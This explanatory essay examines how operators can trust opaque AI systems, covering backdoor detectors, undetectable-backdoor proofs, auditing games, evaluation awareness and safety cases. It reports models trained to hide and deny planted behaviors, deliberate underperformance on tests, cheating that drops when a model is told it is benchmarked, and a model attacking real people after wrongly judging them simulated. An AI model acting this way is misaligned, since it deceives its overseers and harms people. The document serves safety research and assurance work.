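*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a newer detector that examines a suspect model's weights without running the model. It uses a statistic calculated from the weights to rank every token in the vocabulary by how likely it is to belong to a trigger. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models, the top-ranked token came from the trigger. In eight further models, trained with a penalty to defeat the method, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the network but no longer overall.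 Khilar explains this failure but does not fix it. TrojAI's experience suggests that the method also needs testing on much larger models.

An operator that can't find a trigger may still notice when someone uses it. Probes trained on the activations of sleeper agents scored above 0.99 at recognizing that a model was about to misbehave, even when their training examples contained no information about the trigger. An attacker can train a model to evade such monitoring, but *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that a method that does not rely on activations still detected every triggered input in one such model. Finding where a model recognizes the trigger may not be enough to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that the sparse-autoencoder features that detect a trigger do not necessarily control the behavior.

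### Backdoors that no efficient method can detect

All these detectors depend on a trace that a more careful attacker might not leave. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that under certain cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors leave no trace that any efficient method can find. The theorem covers only methods whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, so it doesn't rule out detection by a search that would take billions of years.

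In their example, a bank hires a company to train a network that approves loans. The company could secretly sell applicants tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval, such as different last digits in the requested amount. The bank's tests would show normal accuracy, because almost no honest application contains such a change.

The strength of the result depends on what the bank can inspect. The first two rows of the table come from the 2022 paper, and the third from *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024).

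| Models covered | What the inspector can see | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Only its answers | Nobody can forge a digital signature |
| Two simple kinds of network whose first layer stays random | The weights and the training data | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points), or about finding hidden structure in random data, take too long to solve |
| Any network that its developer has obfuscated, or scrambled to hide how it works | The weights | A very strong form of obfuscation exists |

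In the first case, the model contains a hidden check that accepts only inputs with a valid digital signature, and only the attacker has the key to create one. Nobody else can find even one input for which the model's answer differs from an honest model's. An inspector with the weights might notice the added check, and the proof does not cover that case.

In the second, more surprising case, the attacker runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. Even an inspector who has the finished network and those random numbers can't tell the network from one trained honestly. But the networks in this case are far simpler than a language model.

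The third result extends to language models, but developers do not normally obfuscate their networks, and a buyer could refuse an obfuscated model. The three proofs show that no efficient detector can work on every model if the assumptions hold. None of them shows that a language model trained and delivered in the usual way can hide a backdoor from someone who has the weights.

An attacker who can only poison the training data has fewer options. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples. If 1,000 labeled examples can teach the model to recognize a trigger, a defender with 1,000 similar examples can run the same training to get a model that recognizes it too. The attacker therefore can't rely on a secret rule that the model can learn but the defender can't. Kaneko's experiments on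 four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theory.

This proof assumes that the defender already has examples that activate the backdoor. An operator would usually get these only after an attack, or from testers who had found the trigger by accident, so the result is more useful for blocking new variants of a known trigger than for finding an unknown one.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

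In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare methods that remove backdoors without detecting them to washing your hands without first checking them for germs. The idea behind these methods comes from older work on correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits of the result, but it is wrong for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add 7 and 5 safely, the user picks a random number, say 30, and asks the program for three results:

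- 7 + 30 = 37
- 5 − 30 = 75, because −25 and 75 are the same when only the last two digits count
- 37 + 75 = 12, because the full sum is 112

The random number cancels out, and the user never asks for 7 + 5 directly, so a fault planted there does no harm. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the most common result, that result will almost certainly be correct.

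Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that similar methods work for some machine learning models, using only the model's answers. The true relationship between inputs and answers must be simple, for example close to a linear formula or a small decision tree. If a pump's remaining life depended almost linearly on its sensor readings, the utility could protect a network that predicts it. The utility couldn't protect the pump assistant this way, because nobody knows how to break a maintenance log into random logs whose answers combine into the right one.

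For ordinary networks, TrojAI's teams tried retraining models, removing suspicious neurons and rejecting suspicious inputs. These methods can weaken a backdoor, but nobody can be certain that it is gone. They may also make the model less accurate, so an operator that applies them to every model as a precaution may degrade clean ones too.

### Auditing games

A model can also have a hidden tendency that no particular phrase triggers. In an auditing game, one group trains such a tendency into a model and other people try to discover it. In a 2025 game, Anthropic gave four teams different levels of access to a model that had learned to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it, and to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the aim. In a later game, auditors had to identify models that deliberately did badly on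 tests, and access to the models' answers alone was not enough.

Such games are hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer can't play again. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of a language model with 70 billion parameters, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained them not to admit these behaviors. The agent questioned each model, then could make up to ten guesses, and it succeeded if at least one was right.

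The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58%. With this tool, another model wrote the openings of many plain-text passages, and the suspect model continued them outside its usual chat format. This method doesn't require access to the weights, but it requires control over the exact text the model receives, which a vendor's interface may not allow.

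Tools that examined or changed the model's activations helped less, but they made a big difference in some cases. In one version of the model that was skeptical of laws regulating AI, the agent found this behavior in 1 of 16 attempts without extra tools and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder.

On the models that were hardest to audit, the agent did worse with 9 of the 12 tools than with ordinary conversation, partly because the tools produced false leads. For example, one tool altered a model's activations to make it more honest, but the model then often reported faults it did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. A stronger agent might have ignored more of these leads.

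### Planted and natural flaws

Researchers plant flaws, as DARPA did in its contests, because they need to know the right answer to score a detector. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that their models learned each behavior through narrow fine-tuning, which leaves clear traces, while a tendency that develops during a model's main training could be more diffuse. But their models were also trained to hide their behaviors, so a natural flaw that nothing conceals could be easier to find. The agent's success rate is therefore weak evidence of how often an audit would find a natural flaw.

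TrojAI's evaluators found that clean models can develop triggers without an attacker. For example, a network trained on pictures of cows in fields may rely on the grass to recognize a cow. In one experiment, they trained a network to identify buildings and other sites in satellite images, then looked for conditions that changed its error rate. For military facilities, the error rate was very different in images taken between 8 and 9 o'clock than in images taken at other times. They had tried many time windows and call the analysis exploratory, but the difference was far too large to be a coincidence. An enemy who knew about such a pattern could exploit it like a planted backdoor.

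The teams in TrojAI had to identify tampering, so the program counted it as a false alarm when a detector flagged a clean model because of a natural trigger, one that nobody had planted. These false alarms were a persistent problem. An operator would still want to know about such a trigger, because unplanted faults can also cause failures, as when the F-22's computers failed at the International Date Line.

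## What can operators rely on when they do not understand the system?

The water utility can't rule out a hidden fault in its pump assistant, but it still has to decide whether to use it. Operators of conventional software have long made such decisions on other grounds. Apart from reverse engineering, Ghormley and colleagues examine eight substitutes for understanding and consider each of them useful but weak. All eight have counterparts for AI models:

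| Substitute | What it shows | What it leaves open | Counterpart for AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | How the program behaved on the inputs tried | All other inputs | Benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior |
| Digital signature | The file has not changed since someone signed it | What the file does | Signed weights |
| Malware signatures | Whether the file contains a known malicious pattern | New kinds of attack | Backdoor scanners and filters for known attacks |
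| Monitoring | What the program is doing now | Whether anyone can react in time | A second model that checks the first |
| Mitigations | Certain failures will do less harm | Whether those failures can happen | Restricted access to tools and data, human approval |
| SBOM | Which components the product contains | How they behave | AI bill of materials |
| Development policies | How the developer means to work | What the resulting product can do | AI companies' safety frameworks |
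| Attestation | What the vendor promises | Whether the promise is true | Model cards and companies' risk reports |

A signature doesn't prove who signed the file, because attackers can steal or forge the signing certificate. Antivirus scanners missed most of the incidents that Ghormley and colleagues studied. An attestation, such as a carmaker's certification that its engines meet emission rules, mainly gives the customer someone to hold liable.

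CISA, DARPA, OUSD R&E and NSA wrote in 2025 that attestations, monitoring and SBOMs do not provide enough assurance for national security systems. In the same paper, they urged manufacturers to have a trusted third party attest to their products. A third party has less reason to lie than the vendor, but it still needs some way to find out what the software can do.

Monitoring comes too late for software on a missile in flight, but an engineer at the utility can question a strange recommendation before anyone acts on it. For AI agents, developers often use a second model to review the agent's actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning. However, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence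 & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had expected.

### The fault that testing missed in the Therac-25

In a 1993 investigation, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed a fault in the Therac-25 radiation machine that depended on how fast the operator typed. The machine could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays, which it produced by firing a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. In 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The software needed about eight seconds to set the magnets and missed changes made during that time. The screen showed the corrected entry, but the machine fired the strong beam without the target in place.

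The manufacturer could not reproduce the failure until the hospital's physicist and the operator worked out that it occurred only when the data was entered quickly. Testers who typed slowly could have repeated the treatment thousands of times without triggering it.

The older Therac-20 had the same software fault, but separate protective circuits stopped the beam. The fault blew fuses and is not known to have injured anyone. The manufacturer left these circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software instead.

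This suggests that mitigations deserve more credit than Ghormley and colleagues give them. They rightly distinguish stopping a program when it tries to divide by zero from knowing whether it ever might, but the protective circuits worked even though nobody knew about the fault. Such protection works only if someone can name the dangerous outcome in advance and stopping is safe. Both are true of a radiation beam, but stopping isn't safe for an aircraft's flight controls.

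Tests also provide indirect evidence about the inputs nobody tried. Ghormley and colleagues quote the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who thought the real value of tests was to reveal inadequate methods and skills among the people who made the software. If a few random inputs crash a program, many untested ones probably would too. Similarly, if testers can get dangerous advice from the pump assistant within an hour, the utility should expect there is more to find.

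### Software that recognizes its test

Operators can rely on tests only if the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Volkswagen's emissions software recognized tests and behaved differently during them. AI models increasingly recognize tests too. In December 2026, UK AISI reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

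But a model can suspect a test without changing its behavior. Anthropic examined the model's internal activations during its own tests and found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice, compared with 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic didn't report how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. The 96% therefore doesn't show that the model behaves worse in normal use.

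*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, that comes closer to the Volkswagen case. The model cheated on a task in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. With the same line, its predecessor's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one artificial task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

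Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognized tests so that they could cheat, while Anthropic instructs its models to behave consistently whether or not they think someone is testing them. An investigator with Volkswagen's software could look for the instructions that recognized the test, but a language model has no separate routine for recognizing tests.

Volkswagen's software was also usually right about whether it was being tested, but a model can be wrong. In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with the security test it was taking at AISI. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an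 attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to take bad behavior seriously even if the model seems to think that nothing is real.

Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring emissions in ordinary driving, and an operator can likewise test a system under ordinary conditions. The utility could run the assistant on real logs for several months without acting on its advice, then compare its recommendations with what the engineers found. Because the logs would be real, the assistant would be unlikely to detect that it was being tested. But the trial would include few emergencies, and the assistant might detect staged ones.

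### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms have used safety cases for decades. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced them for its own models that year. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

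For the pump assistant, the main claim might be that bad advice will not cause a pump to fail unnoticed. The utility could support this with two further claims: engineers inspect every pump twice a year whatever the assistant recommends, and the assistant can't operate any valves. A reviewer can check both without understanding the model's weights. If the utility later cancels the inspections to save money, a reviewer can see which supporting claim no longer holds.

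But people can write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. The people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they missed the fire hazard.

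Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a similar structure. Two of its numbered claims are that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. One limitation it lists is that the models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report's section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. But their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, not that Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident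 that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a customer who read only that version could not have judged the monitoring as well as the reviewers did.

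METR later got much more data when it reviewed a different section, on AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

An argument that relies on a model's limited capabilities must be redone for every stronger model. These reviews also concern catastrophic harm, so the utility cannot use them to judge whether the advice about pump 7 is good.

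### Must the evidence come from inside the software?

Ghormley and colleagues argue that critical missions need evidence from the software itself. An operator that doesn't know what the software could do can't assess the risk, choose suitable mitigations or estimate how much risk remains. An honest vendor, a careful development process and a thousand passed tests don't rule out a case where the software misbehaves, and an attacker will look for one. An operator that can do its own analysis also doesn't have to tell the vendor about a secret mission, and it can reject a dangerous product before depending on it.

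The main objection is that this evidence often doesn't exist. Applied strictly, Sandia's standard would exclude language models from critical work, since researchers can explain only small parts of what such a model does. That may sometimes be right, but relying on people instead has risks too, since a tired engineer can overlook a failing pump. Evidence from inside the system can also mislead. The Therac-25's developers had the source code and still believed the machine was safe.

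Ghormley and colleagues want automated tools to replace much of the error-prone manual work, and they expect even incomplete tools to prevent some failures.

### Is tested reliability enough?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilizes mood. The philosopher Alex John London used these examples in 2019 to argue that medicine should not insist on explainable AI. Theories about why a treatment works have often been wrong, but careful trials can show whether it works. If an opaque system diagnoses more accurately than a transparent one, insisting on an explanation could lead to avoidable deaths.

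Tests can also support precise claims. Suppose the assistant handles 3,000 randomly chosen logs without a serious error. If its true rate of serious errors were 1 in 1,000, the chance of such a result would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The utility can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1 in a million, the utility would need about 3 million logs without a serious error.

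This calculation assumes that future logs resemble the tested ones, and an attacker's logs would not. A vendor can also replace a model overnight, whereas pills from the pharmacy contain the same drug as those in the trial. And because copies of a model are identical, they can all make the same mistake on the same day, while patients vary in how they react to a drug.

Defenders of this position can point out that drug regulators face some of these problems too. They approve a drug for specific uses, require new evidence when a manufacturer changes it, and keep watching for side effects. An operator that holds the weights can similarly keep using the version it tested and limit it to tasks like those in the trial. But unlike drug regulators, the operator has to worry that an attacker will design inputs to make the model fail.

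### Should high-stakes models be readable from the start?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputes that people must choose between an accurate model and one they can understand. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that any simpler explanation of an opaque model must be wrong for some inputs, because an explanation that was always right could replace the model.

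Rudin's best-known example predicts that someone will be arrested again within two years if they are a man aged 18 to 20, are aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offenses, or have more than three earlier offenses. On data from Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial product whose formula is secret. Anyone can check the rules and object to them, for instance because they treat men and women differently.

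Rudin proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable one performs as well. The utility could apply this to the neural network that estimates how long a pump will last. A few rules about vibration, temperature and age might be as accurate, and an engineer could correct a wrong rule.

The argument is weaker for the pump assistant, which has to read text. Rudin's group has built readable image classifiers, which compare parts of a picture with stored examples, but no readable model handles language as well as a large neural network. OpenAI's sparse language models are easier to read but need far more computing power for the same ability. DARPA's CLARA program is exploring another approach, which combines machine learning with automated reasoning (software that draws conclusions from explicit logical rules). Earlier systems of this kind had significant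 limitations, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*.

The utility can take a different position for each task. It could use readable rules to estimate pump life and a tested language model to rank inspections, and let neither control the valves. The choice is much harder for a military that wants a language model to help select targets. Only an opaque model can do the work, the enemy can plant misleading inputs, and a mistake can kill people. Tests are weakest under these conditions, and examining the model's internals does not yet provide sufficient evidence. The military should not use the model for this purpose unless people check each target against independent information and have enough time to reject it.

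### What governments tell operators to do

In December 2025, CISA and Australia's cyber security agency, with partners in several other countries, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and turbines. The guidance advises operators to ask vendors whether and how their products use AI, to test AI systems before connecting them to live equipment, and to keep a person responsible for safety. Operators should also be able to continue without the AI if it fails, so staff need to keep the skills to run the plant manually. The agencies consider large language models almost certainly unsuitable for making safety decisions in such plants.

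This advice is voluntary, and an operator can follow most of it without understanding the model. Following it mainly limits the damage a fault can do, as the Therac-20's protective circuits did.

### DARPA's AI Forge program

The US government is also funding research that could give operators better evidence. DARPA and the National Science Foundation developed AI Forge with the government's AI standards center. In January 2026 they brought together eight leading AI companies and AI officials from more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies. In June, DARPA published the resulting plan, which sets out 15 research challenges in interpretability, control and robustness against attack.

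Several of the challenges concern problems that operators already have. One is to find the cause of a failure that develops over many steps when the model's internals are inaccessible, which would help customers who have only a vendor's interface. Another is to develop tests that predict how an AI agent will perform in real use, because today's agents can "game" a test once they recognize it. The test results should become part of a broader assurance case, another name for a safety case. A third is to limit the harm from poisoned training data, since nobody can guarantee the integrity of data collected from the whole internet.

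A revised version has nine challenges and adds AI assurance as a fourth area, according to GovSignals, which runs the program's website. One of the new challenges is to keep the evidence for a system's safety valid as conditions change. Interpretability now has two challenges instead of five, which are predicting failures and establishing their causes. Automated interpretability and provenance no longer have their own challenges, although researchers may still work on them under other headings.

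Each project lasts 12 months, and the first round capped budgets at $1.5 million, not counting computing costs. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions in August 2026 but no active projects or published results, and no awards appear to have been publicly announced since. Even if all 129 institutions received the maximum, the total would be less than $200 million, far below the CHIPS Act-scale investment in software understanding that DARPA and three other agencies called for in 2025.

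AI Forge draws little on DARPA's earlier work on binaries, at least openly. The June plan does not mention binary analysis or decompilation, although it includes related ideas such as signing files and comparing versions. Only universities and military academies can take part, which excludes the national laboratory Sandia and the Johns Hopkins laboratory that built CodeCut. But the listed participants include Purdue, Carnegie Mellon, Georgia Tech and Colorado State, which all worked on DARPA's binary programs, so their researchers could still bring some of that experience to AI Forge.
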